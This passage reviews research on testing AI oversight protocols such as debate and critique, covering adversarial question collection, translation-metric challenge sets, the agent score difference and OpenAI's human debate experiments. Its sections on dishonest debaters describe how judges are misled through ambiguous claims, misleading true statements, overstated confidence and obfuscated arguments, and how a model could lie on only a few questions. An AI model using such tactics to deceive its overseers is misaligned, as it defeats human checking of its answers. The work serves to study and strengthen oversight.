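For their early experiments, Nie and colleagues and Bartolo and colleagues hired writers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Amazon announced that it would close the service on September 30, 2026, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. The same article cites a 2023 study in which 46% of surveyed workers had used AI on their jobs, so an organiser who recruits elsewhere should still check how much of the writing is the writers' own. A test of debate on expert questions would need specialist writers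 even if Mechanical Turk stayed open.

### Pointing the loop at a debate

People could check answers to the original Dynabench tasks by reading a short text. Kiela and colleagues point out that checking is harder when a model writes freely, because there may be no ground truth for judging whether it failed. They suggest, among other things, turning such tasks into multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong answers. Many debate experiments already use this format, so debate is one of the easier protocols to test this way.

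A version for debate could work as follows:

1. An outside writer submits a question, the correct answer, the evidence for it and a tempting wrong answer.
2. Two debaters each defend one of the answers for the full number of rounds.
3. The judge, who can't see the evidence except where the debaters quote it, reads the debate and says how likely each answer is to be correct.
4. The writer sees the debate and the verdict. The attempt succeeds if the judge favoured the wrong answer.
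5. Checkers who can see all the evidence confirm that the writer's answer was correct.
6. After a round, the developers retrain the debaters, instruct the judge differently or change the rules. They then run the old items again alongside the new ones.

For critique, an attempt would succeed if the judge accepted a flawed answer or rejected a sound one after reading the criticism. In either case, each attempt has to run the whole protocol. If an item makes one debater say something foolish but the judge still reaches the right verdict, the protocol hasn't failed.

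The checkers need to know something that the judge doesn't. They can read the story if the question is about one hidden from the judge, and they can run tests for a programming problem. For a question in medicine or law, they would have to be specialists, and specialists can disagree. If writers' answers were doubtful 13% of the time, the rate at which debaters questioned answers in Michael and colleagues' study, most of a reliable protocol's apparent failures would be on bad items.

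Human judges also create problems that a simple classifier doesn't. A writer can try ten versions of a statement on the same model, because the model doesn't remember the earlier attempts. But a person who has judged one version of a question has already heard most of the arguments, so each retry needs a new judge. Judges who know that writers are trying to trick them may also pick whichever answer looks less plausible, which would raise their accuracy on trick questions and lower it on ordinary ones. Mixing in ordinary questions would make that strategy less attractive and show whether judges were using it.

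The organisers would also need comparison scores. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, criticise most Dynabench tasks for lacking human scores on the same items. The organisers could use the baselines from earlier debate experiments, a judge working alone and a judge with all the evidence. Scores for judges working alone would show whether a debate led judges to the wrong answer on a question they usually get right, or only failed to help on one they would have got wrong anyway.

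Writers may also concentrate on one fault at a time, and a system repaired for the newest fault may repeat old mistakes. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend testing on the items from every round, together with any good fixed test set. Retesting on old items matters even more for an oversight protocol, because changing the rules produces a different protocol, whose results on those items can't be assumed.

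### What 500 failures would cost

Adversarial items are fairly expensive to collect even when the opponent is a model that answers instantly. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an inference item at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two earlier datasets whose writers had no model to beat. If the opponent is a human judge instead, time becomes the main expense.

Suppose each trial takes 10 minutes of a judge's time and one trial in ten ends in a wrong verdict. Finding one failure then takes an average of 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 minutes of judging. Collecting 500 failing items would take 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours, not counting the time to check labels. That is about 21 weeks of full-time work for one judge.

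Label checks would raise the total. If checkers rejected half of the apparent failures, as in the later inference rounds, the judges would need about 1,667 hours to produce 500 usable items. The checkers would also need time, and because the stories in QuALITY run to several thousand words, reading one might take 20 minutes. Checking labels before the debates would avoid wasting judges' time on bad questions, but with one failure in ten, the checkers would have to review about ten times as many items as if they checked only the failures.

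Chance is a further problem, because even a good judge sometimes makes a mistake on a fair question. Suppose that 5 of every 100 items are real traps, on which judges go wrong 80% of the time, and that judges also go wrong on about 6% of the other 95. Only four of the roughly ten wrong verdicts in 100 trials would come from the traps. If a second judge tried those ten items, between three and four would fool both judges, and nearly all of these would be real traps. But each would have taken a little over 300 judge-minutes to find. Bartolo and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale in their retraining experiment, with copies of a model that differed only by chance.

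The estimates for 500 items, each starting from 10 minutes per trial, are:

| Assumption | Judge-hours |
| --- | --- |
| One trial in ten fails, and every failure counts | 833 |
| One trial in ten fails, and checkers reject half of the failures | 1,667 |
| One trial in ten fails, and a second judge must also be wrong | about 2,560 |
| One trial in fifty fails, and every failure counts | 4,167 |

The last row means that a better protocol takes more work to test. This happened on a smaller scale in the inference rounds, where the average number of tries per passage nearly doubled once writers faced a stronger model. An organiser with a fixed budget may have to settle for far fewer than 500 failures, or report how many hours of searching it took to find them.

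### Using models as judges

Replacing the human judge with a model would save most of this time, because a model can read a debate in seconds. It would also make retries easier, because the model can start each trial with no memory of the previous one. If the protocol is meant to use a model judge in practice, the test can use the same model without any loss, but problems arise when the model stands in for people.

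Earlier debate experiments give mixed evidence on how well a model judge would stand in for a human one. Debate helped model judges about as much as it helped people in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but it helped model judges less reliably in Carro and colleagues'. A writer who tests arguments only on a model judge might collect some that wouldn't mislead a person, and would miss some that would. People get tired or lose track of a long exchange, and they may trust a confident tone or have strong feelings about a subject. A model judge may not be affected by some of these things, and may have other weaknesses.

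Using several different models would make the results less dependent on any one of them. Kiela and colleagues recommend this for ordinary adversarial collection, but the models can still share a weakness that people don't have, or lack one that people do have.

To reduce the human time needed, model judges could search for items that fool them, and human judges could then check those items. If people also gave the wrong verdict on 40% of the items that fooled the models, each human failure would take 25 judge-minutes (10 minutes per item ÷ 0.4), and 500 failures would take about 208 hours instead of 833. If people failed on only 10% of those items, the same rate as without the search, the search would save no judge time.

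The search would still leave out questions that mislead only people. To estimate how many, the organisers could give people a random sample of the items that the models judged correctly. A sample of 100 would take about 17 hours. If people got eight of them wrong, the model judges would be missing failures at nearly the rate assumed for the all-human search.

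## What do test sets written by outside specialists reveal about graders and critics?

Adversarial collection produces many failures, and someone then has to work out what they have in common. With a challenge set, a specialist first names a weakness that a system may have, then writes cases that isolate it and reports the score on those cases separately.

The idea comes from machine translation. To translate "she swam across the river" into French, a translator normally has to rearrange it as something like "she crossed the river swimming". A specialist who suspects that a system copies English sentence structure can write a set of such sentences and count the failures. In a large test of ordinary text, failures on one kind of sentence barely change the score and can get "hidden in the average" (WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, 2025). Isabelle and colleagues tested translation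 systems on structural differences between languages in 2017, and *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) traces the general approach back to King and Falkedal in 1990.

### Outside teams against automatic graders

WMT also runs a competition for metrics, the programs that grade translations. Some metrics compare a translation with a reference, which is a professional's translation, and others compare it only with the original sentence. Since 2022, outside teams have been able to submit challenge sets for the metrics. This is the closest established practice to testing an overseer, because a metric that gives high scores to fluent but wrong translations makes the same mistake as a judge who accepts a convincing wrong answer. But a metric has no debaters to help it, so we learn more from the results about judges than about whole protocols.

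The organisers call the outside teams breakers and the metric developers builders. According to the rules and timetable from WMT (2026), the 2026 edition went like this:

1. Breakers wrote cases that they expected current metrics to score badly, and sent them in by July 16.
2. The organisers added these cases to the competition's test data and released everything on July 23. Builders had until August 2 to run their metrics on it.
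3. On August 3 the breakers got their cases back with every metric's scores, and did their own analysis.

Breakers have more control than the writers on Dynabench because they choose the kind of case and decide what counts as a failure. None of the three rounds includes an independent check of the breakers' labels. Builders can refuse cases in languages outside the official list. WMT limits each breaking team to a million tokens (word fragments) so that the slower metrics can process them all.

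### How ACES isolates a weakness

ACES was the largest of four challenge sets submitted in 2022. It has 36,476 cases in 146 language pairs, covering 68 kinds of error. Amrhein and colleagues concentrated on errors of meaning because modern systems produce fluent text even when the meaning is wrong, and such errors can be dangerous in medicine and law. They took most of their categories from an existing catalogue of translation errors and added two more, for translations into the wrong language and translations that conflict with knowledge about the world.

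Each case contains an original sentence, a reference translation and two other translations, one of which is worse because of a named error. The metric passes if it scores the better translation higher. In one case, a German sentence makes clear that a manager fired a female baker, but the reference, "The manager fired the baker", leaves out the baker's sex. One translation has "the female baker" and the other "the male baker", so only the German shows which is correct. Other cases have a male baker, so that a metric can't pass by always favoring the same sex.

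The word "since" shows why this balance matters. It can mean "because" or "from the time that", and ACES has 106 cases of each, in which the French original makes the meaning clear. In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) repeated the test on the following year's metrics, and one of them, MetricX-23, got all 106 of the "from the time that" cases right and all 106 of the "because" cases wrong. Its average was 50%, the score expected from random guessing, but it apparently made no use of the French word and favoured the same English reading every time.

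Unlike an adversarially collected test set, ACES includes cases that existing metrics got right. Amrhein and colleagues added easy categories so that they would notice if a later metric did worse on something earlier ones handled well. Comparisons between metrics are also fairer because nobody chose the cases to defeat a particular metric.

Software produced most of the cases. To create an omission, for example, a program deleted a phrase from the original sentence and translated what was left. The authors wrote other cases by hand, but only in languages they spoke.

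### The scores and what they hide

For each category, Amrhein and colleagues calculate

τ = (cases passed − cases failed) ÷ (cases passed + cases failed)

A metric that passes 80 cases out of 100 scores (80 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.6. It would score 1 if it passed every case and 0 if it passed half of them. A metric fails a case if it gives both translations the same score.

They also combine the ten categories into a weighted total, the ACES-Score. Additions, omissions, mistranslations, overtranslations (too specific) and undertranslations (too vague) each have a weight of 5, punctuation has 0.1, and the other four categories have 1 each, so a perfect metric would score 29.1. The weights are a judgement about which errors matter, and the authors advise readers not to draw conclusions from the total alone.

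The 2023 results show why. The table converts τ into the approximate share of cases passed for three of the 33 metrics. CometKiwi, which uses no reference, had the highest total, and XCOMET-Ensemble was the best of those that use one. BLEU, an old metric that counts word sequences shared with the reference, beat only a baseline that gave random scores.

| Kind of error | CometKiwi | XCOMET-Ensemble | BLEU |
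| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 77% | 66% | 87% |
| Omission | 96% | 89% | 71% |
| Mistranslation | 81% | 83% | 39% |
| Undertranslation | 80% | 81% | 7% |
| Real-world knowledge | 79% | 85% | 12% |
| Wrong language | 35% | 29% | 83% |
| ACES-Score (maximum 29.1) | 18.0 | 17.3 | −2.9 |

The best translation metric overall did worse than chance when one of the translations was in the wrong language. BLEU did well there because a text in another language shares few words with the reference. Amrhein and colleagues suspect that the newer metrics do poorly because their underlying language models represent a sentence similarly in any language. They found no metric that was best in every category in either year, and they recommend combining metrics of different designs.

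Metrics can also favour a wrong translation because it resembles the reference. One Spanish sentence names Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. In the hardest version, the wrong translation copies the reference but changes Madonna to "Garza", while the right one gives all three names in a sentence worded quite differently. As cases got closer to this version, metrics that use a reference got worse much faster than those that don't. On a related set, where the wrong translation reuses the reference's words with a different meaning, metrics with a reference passed about 52.5% of cases and those without one about 63.5%. A judge who checks answers against a model answer could similarly mark down a correct answer because it is worded differently.

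The 2023 test also included GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark the errors in a translation and is the metric most like the model judges in debate experiments. It scored only 6.4, below the average of 10.0. Ties may explain part of the low score, since a grader that finds no error in either translation gives both the same score. Language models have since become much better graders. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report that language models now lead at ranking whole translation systems, although older metrics are still better at scoring individual passages.

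### Newer sets find other weaknesses

Four outside teams submitted challenge sets in 2025, and each found a problem:

- **CoDrift** contains translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Metrics that work without a reference often gave them high scores.
- **GAMBIT+** pairs a masculine and a feminine translation of a sentence that doesn't give the person's sex. A fair metric should score both about the same. All ten metrics in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference, with an average gap of under 4% for some and over 100% for one. Most favoured the masculine version overall, but often the feminine one for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.
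- **MSLC25** tests poor translations and odd cases such as empty text, to which some metrics gave unexpected scores.
- **SSA-MTE** compares metrics with human ratings in 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most correlations were below 0.4, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa they fell to about 0.1. A simple metric from 2015 that counts shared character sequences did about as well as the strongest newly trained entry.

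CoDrift tests for a known kind of failure, much like ACES. GAMBIT+ can be used without knowing which translation is better, because the two scores should match. SSA-MTE tests a new domain more than a single weakness, using ordinary translations in languages that metric developers have mostly neglected. Of the four sets, it comes closest to measuring how a metric would perform in everyday use, although only for those languages.

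Breakers continued to submit new sets in 2026. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) includes QEbreak, a pre-registered audit of whether metrics treat omissions and additions differently. Pre-registration means recording the analysis plan before seeing the results. This is useful when breakers analyse their own cases, because it stops them from finding a weakness in the scores and then presenting it as the one they suspected.

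### Did the critic find the real flaw?

GAMBIT+'s method would be easy to use on a debate judge. Someone who suspects that judges favour whoever speaks last could show a judge two written arguments in both orders and check whether the verdict changes. But prepared arguments test only the judge. In a real debate the debaters write their own arguments, so an outsider testing the whole protocol can supply only the question and the answers, and the debaters may never produce the situation the outsider wanted to test.

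Specialists can also supply solutions with known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed that a solution was correct or recorded where it went wrong. Some errors were models' own mistakes. Experts wrote others, and reviewed still others that a model had inserted on request.

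A judge scored only on its verdict gets full marks for rejecting a wrong solution, even if its objection is made up. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave models two tasks: to say whether a solution is correct or flawed, and to identify the flaw. Another model checked whether the answer to the second task described the same error as the expert's note.

The table shows the best result by any model on a selection of the material, with a human comparison for the second task. The first column gives an F1 score, which combines the share of correct solutions that a model identified with the share of solutions it called correct that really were. F1 scores have a maximum of 1 and aren't directly comparable with the percentages beside them.

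| Material | Best model, correct or flawed (F1) | Best model, names the flaw | Human experts, name the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but the wrong reason | not applicable | 40% | 26% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

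The fourth row is the most worrying for debate and critique. It covers arguments that correctly say whether a program works but give a wrong explanation. The best model identified the error in the explanation only 40% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this problem, because anyone who accepted the argument would reach the right verdict. But humans scored even lower, and Recchia and colleagues think some cases may be ambiguous, so 40% probably understates the model's ability somewhat.

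The models' relative performance on the two skills also differed within a single subject. On the science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse than both at identifying the flaw. An experimenter who measured only verdicts would have treated the three as about equally good critics. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

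Recchia and colleagues chose the subjects themselves, and four of their five datasets rework existing question sets. They weren't promoting a particular protocol, so they had less reason to choose favourable tasks than the inventors of a new kind of debate would. But they tested models working alone, and anyone who uses the data to test a protocol still has to decide which subjects to include. Unlike ACES, the data groups cases by subject rather than by type of error, so a developer can't tell from a low score in medicine whether the critic misses wrong dosages or faulty logic. Recchia and colleagues add that the errors may not resemble those of a deceptive model, or of one trained to win debates.

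### The agent score difference

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to judge accuracy for another reason. The model they tried chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be right just as often. But that judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the protocol would provide no oversight.

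Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The experimenters run the protocol twice on each question. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and *p*(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run it argues for the false answer, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false one. Then

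agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the model defends it, and the false answer 0.6 when the model defends that. These needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. The difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29. A positive difference means the model is rewarded more for honesty than for lying. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is 0. If the lie is more convincing than the truth, the difference is negative, and training on the judge's verdicts would reward lying.

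In debate, if two identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge sees the same debate whichever answer the model under test defends, so the measure depends only on how much probability the judge gives to the true answer. In consultancy, the two runs differ. The measure doesn't depend on how often the consultant is wrong, so the disputed coin toss is no longer needed.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' trial used a version of the score that uses squared errors instead of logarithms and has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its rules. A judge with no help scored 1.24, and one who read a single argument scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the model, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Questioning the model apparently made the judge easier to manipulate.

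Debate's lead over the unaided judge looks smaller when converted into probabilities. For the unaided judge and for debates with simultaneous speeches, this version of the measure equals four times the average probability given to the true answer, minus 2. The unaided judge therefore gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%, and debate raised this to about 85% or 86%.

The authors chose the tasks here as well, using 100 school-level mathematics problems with wrong answers written by a model. They picked mathematics so that they could give the debaters a calculator that the judge didn't have. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, and they describe the experiment as a demonstration. They offer other researchers the measure and a program that runs any protocol on any set of questions with known answers. An outsider could use the program with their own questions and get comparable results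 for different protocols. The method assumes that a model told to argue for a false answer behaves much like a genuinely deceptive one.

Like an ACES-Score, an average agent score difference can hide weaknesses. Suppose 90 questions out of 100 each have a difference of 0.29, as in the earlier example. On the other ten, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.4 when the model defends it, and the false answer 0.7 when the model defends that one, so the difference is log 0.4 − log 0.7 ≈ −0.56. The average is still about +0.20, although lying scores better than honesty on one question in ten. A model in training could learn to be honest on most questions and lie on ones like those ten. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst results as well as the average, and a challenge set would help by grouping the questions so that a bad group stands out.

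### Unsuspected weaknesses and published answers

Specialists can only write cases for weaknesses they suspect. ACES covered 68 kinds of error, but its additions were short phrases, and its invented content was mainly changed names, numbers and dates, or nonsense words. It had no category for translations that drift from the subject, which CoDrift later showed to be a common problem. A metric could have passed every case in ACES and still failed to detect this drift.

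Asking several teams helps, as long as they suspect different kinds of error. In 2022, two of the other three sets each covered five kinds, which clearly overlapped with those in ACES. The fourth, from the German research centre DFKI, covered over 100 kinds for German and English, many of them missing from ACES. Debate has no equivalent of the error catalogue that Amrhein and colleagues started from, so specialists would rely more on their own guesses about how judges go wrong. Adversarial collection could supply some of those guesses, since its writers often find failures that nobody had named.

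Developers can also train on a challenge set once it is public, and both ACES and FindTheFlaws can be downloaded. Amrhein and colleagues reused the ACES cases in 2023, a year after publishing them, and found that some metrics had improved while others had become worse. These mixed results don't look like the effect of widespread training on ACES, but they don't rule out such training for any particular metric.

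WMT reduces the problem by inviting new sets every year and giving builders only ten days with the data. However, each case's identifier includes the name of its challenge set, so unless the organisers remove the name, a builder could pick out the challenge cases and treat them differently.

Keeping some cases secret isn't enough if they closely resemble the published ones. A developer who trains on thousands of sentences about bakers and managers may produce a metric that passes new sentences of the same kind but still makes little use of the original when the ambiguous word is "since". A stricter test would hold back whole categories of error. For an oversight protocol, the task-setter could publish cases with flaws such as misleading quotations and arithmetic slips, and keep a third kind of flaw secret until the developers had finalized the rules and finished training.

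## What happened when testers looked for tasks on which debate and critique fail?

The fullest recorded search for failures of an oversight protocol was at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. A small team ran debates between people, looked for ways the debater with the wrong answer could win, and changed the rules each time they found one. They fixed several problems this way, then found one they couldn't fix. The team chose the questions and did most of the searching themselves, and two members, Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, had helped invent the debate protocol.

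### Physics questions for judges who don't know physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from the second half of 2019 in which two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other tried to win with a clearly worse one. The debaters stood in for future AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

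The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful reasoning but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team had also tried a task much like the one in the later QuALITY experiments, but they preferred physics, partly because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, which they thought a useful protocol would have to handle.

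At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen only the question and judges who had read a single explanation, right or wrong. The online workers rushed, but the debates were still unreliable when smart, motivated judges questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on a case.

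The team then set a simpler target, which was that judges should identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes with the debate. This was quicker to check than a statistical comparison with baselines, so the team could revise the rules more often. They also wanted all participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a basic disadvantage, a standard that only participants can apply.

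### Running, breaking and redesigning

The team worked in a loop:

1. Run debates and see whether the judges reach the right verdicts.
2. If they reliably do, try harder to break the protocol. Hold more debates, pick harder questions, bring in red teams (people who play the attacker) from inside and outside, or offer a bounty.
3. If they don't, pin down the reason with a practical example or a mathematical description.
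4. Change the rules to remove that problem without creating an obvious new one.
5. Make the new rules practical for people to follow, and start again.

Outside red teams and the bounty come in only after the protocol appears to work. In 2019 the protocol still had many easy-to-find failures, so the team did most of the testing internally. They hoped to find a form of debate that survived the hardest questions and most devious opponents they could find or, failing that, a clear account of why debate can't work for some class of questions.

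Barnes and colleagues describe the early problems, and Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list the later ones. The main ones that the team believed they had fixed were:

| What a dishonest debater could do | Change to the rules |
| --- | --- |
| Dodge questions and steer the debate away from weak points | Both sides make short claims, and each round goes deeper into one disputed claim |
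| Make an ambiguous claim and choose its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when the claim was made |
| Use true claims to give a misleading impression | Debaters can dispute whether the claims, taken together, support the answer |
| Keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater pays a little of their score to choose the next claim |
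| Overstate how certain a claim is | Scores depend on the probabilities each side gives, and no longer just on who wins |

Ambiguity was a problem in a debate about an iceberg, with air trapped inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow, because the ice and air together don't displace more. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the switch to the judge.

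A saved copy of a language model debater doesn't know which step the opponent will attack, so it has to settle on one meaning or risk contradicting itself. Researchers can't save a copy of a person, so the team instead went back to the original claim and replayed the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. This relied on both players' good faith.

The last problem in the table comes from a win-or-lose rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater beats an honest one 98 times in 100. With a logarithmic score, exaggerating gains about 0.02 points in each of those 98 cases and loses about 5.3 in each of the other two. Over 100 claims, the dishonest debater gains 2.0 points and loses 10.6, so the honest number scores better.

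The team found most of these weaknesses by having people play the dishonest side, and none of the weaknesses depended on an unusual physics question. A task-setter who could only submit questions might have missed them, unless the debaters happened to try the same tricks.

### A flaw that neither side can find

One failure persisted through all these changes. An early case arose when Beth Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Barnes was sure that without friction it would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to support a different answer. The honest side was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't identify the mistake.

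Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. In debate, an argument counts as sound if the opponent can't point out a flaw, so the wrong answer can win even when both debaters know it is wrong.

In Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, Bob could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Real debaters won't always be able to do this. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime without finding its factors, but no known method for ordinary computers can find those factors efficiently.

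Suppose the dishonest debater says the number is prime. The debater divides the range below the number's square root in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. Exactly one of the number's prime factors lies in that range, so the honest debater knows that one claim is false but would have to find the factor to say which. If the honest debater guesses, the opponent divides the chosen half again and makes the same two claims. After ten guesses, the chance that the chosen part still contains the factor is 1 in 1,024.

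Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain to the judge that a mistake in the proof behind the quick test would be far easier to find than a factor. Their honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. An honest argument, like a dishonest one, can be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it must contain a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks one step at random will find it correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one.

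The testers mapped out two honest physics arguments for comparison. Each already contained around 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which the testers thought was probably too much to expect.

Barnes's team could see how to construct such dishonest arguments for all the physics questions it was studying. The evidence that these arguments work on judges is informal, and the team reports no win rates. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that they work. It had written several of the arguments, "eyeballed" them, and concluded that someone who practised could get good at making them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically. Irving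 and others had already raised the general problem in theory, so there was good reason to expect it, but the experiments don't show how often it would decide a real debate.

### What an outsider would have changed

In August 2020 Barnes publicly invited people to play the dishonest debater against the team's trained honest debaters. Volunteers needed to be good at physics, argument and deception, and ideally to believe that a dishonest strategy could win. The team supplied the questions, the rules, the website and the judges, who had five minutes to judge the final round. Most of the questions were harder ones from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, and a few were probability puzzles.

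Barnes offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, but mentioned prizes for dishonest wins only as a possible later step, so volunteers arguing for a wrong answer had no payment to gain from winning. They could choose how to argue, but they had less control than someone who picks the items because the team had already chosen the question.

The team were serious about finding failures, and they published a result that counted against their own proposal. They also knew the rules well enough to see which failures they could fix. Outsiders could have helped most by checking the result. Physicists who hadn't seen the team write the arguments could have looked for the flaws in them, with a record of how many they found and how long they took. Someone else could then have run enough debates to report how often the wrong answer won.

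The team's criteria for a good question excluded cases where the debaters know the answer only from observation. Barnes told Filan that debate handles such knowledge poorly, giving the example of a rule of thumb that has always worked but that nobody can justify step by step. An outsider might also have chosen a domain that tests this weakness, such as medical diagnosis, where doctors rely partly on experience.

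### Prover-estimator debate

The main theoretical reply to the obfuscated arguments problem no longer requires the honest side to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits the case for its answer into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely the claims are to be true.
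3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that claim in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that a human judge can check.

The prover scores points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly names the direction of that error. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, so the estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and so gain little. If the prover does the same with that claim, the error falls to about one percentage point.

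This creates a new difficulty for honest provers, because an estimator can defeat a correct argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

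Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 claims are all true. If exactly one claim is judged wrongly, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each claim has a 1% chance of error but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100. Suppose instead that the conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug found, and two thirds found that it works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4.

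Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest prover can expect a positive score against any estimator if it has a stable argument and can answer every smaller claim in that argument. Second, for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can hold the prover's average score from wrong answers close to zero, even if the argument is unstable and neither side can answer the smaller claims. The protocol rejects a correct answer if the only practical argument for it is unstable.

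The estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's only if each step contains few claims. The bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. An argument that weighs dozens of studies in one step can therefore require far too much effort under this bound, even if it is very stable.

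The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over a given collection of questions, so a prover could still win with wrong answers on a small group of them. An adversarial task-setter might find that group and build a test from it. The estimator's strategy depends on the prover it faces, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee the estimator's performance on the new test unless the estimator adapted to it.

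The proof needed correction because the original authors, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, had defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who were not among the original authors, found and fixed the mistake and are listed as authors on the version dated July 2026.

### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, presents a protocol that no longer relies on averages. One debater, Alice, again splits a claim into smaller ones, but now she must also say which of them are true. The other debater, Bob, then works out how sensitive Alice's conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with a higher chance for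 those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that claim. A human judge checks the last claim.

Suppose Alice says two thirds of the published papers on a subject support a modelling assumption, and a majority is enough to justify it. If the assumption isn't justified, Alice must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from those she counted has at least a one in four chance of exposing the error. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

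If every step has a sensitivity of at most ρ and there are *d* steps, a wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three steps, this minimum is 1 in 64. One debate would usually miss the error, but about 190 repetitions would catch it with 95% probability. That is many debates, but far fewer than the 970,299 final claims someone would have to check if each of the three steps had 99 parts.

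The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. So in theory, an adversarial task-setter can't defeat the protocol by collecting questions on which it fails. But the protocol is useful only for questions where Alice has a stable argument for a correct answer.

Li and colleagues also prove that this limit is hard to avoid. They treat human judgement as a black box, so a protocol can use a person's verdict but not any knowledge of how the person reached it. Under that assumption, no protocol can reliably check these arguments with substantially fewer than ρ^*d* human verdicts. If every one of 100 claims is essential at each step, three steps require on the order of a million verdicts.

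Both results are theoretical and assume that the human judges the final claim correctly. They don't cover a judge who misunderstands that claim or trusts a confident tone, so a test with real judges would still be necessary. Testers can use the theory to look for difficult cases. Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had many claims, and an error in any one could undermine the conclusion. The questions on which they found the problem may therefore fall outside both guarantees, unless someone can find more robust arguments for the same answers. On such questions, the new protocols will probably fail mainly by rejecting correct answers, so a tester who counted only accepted wrong answers would miss most of the failures.

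### Bugs planted to fool a critic

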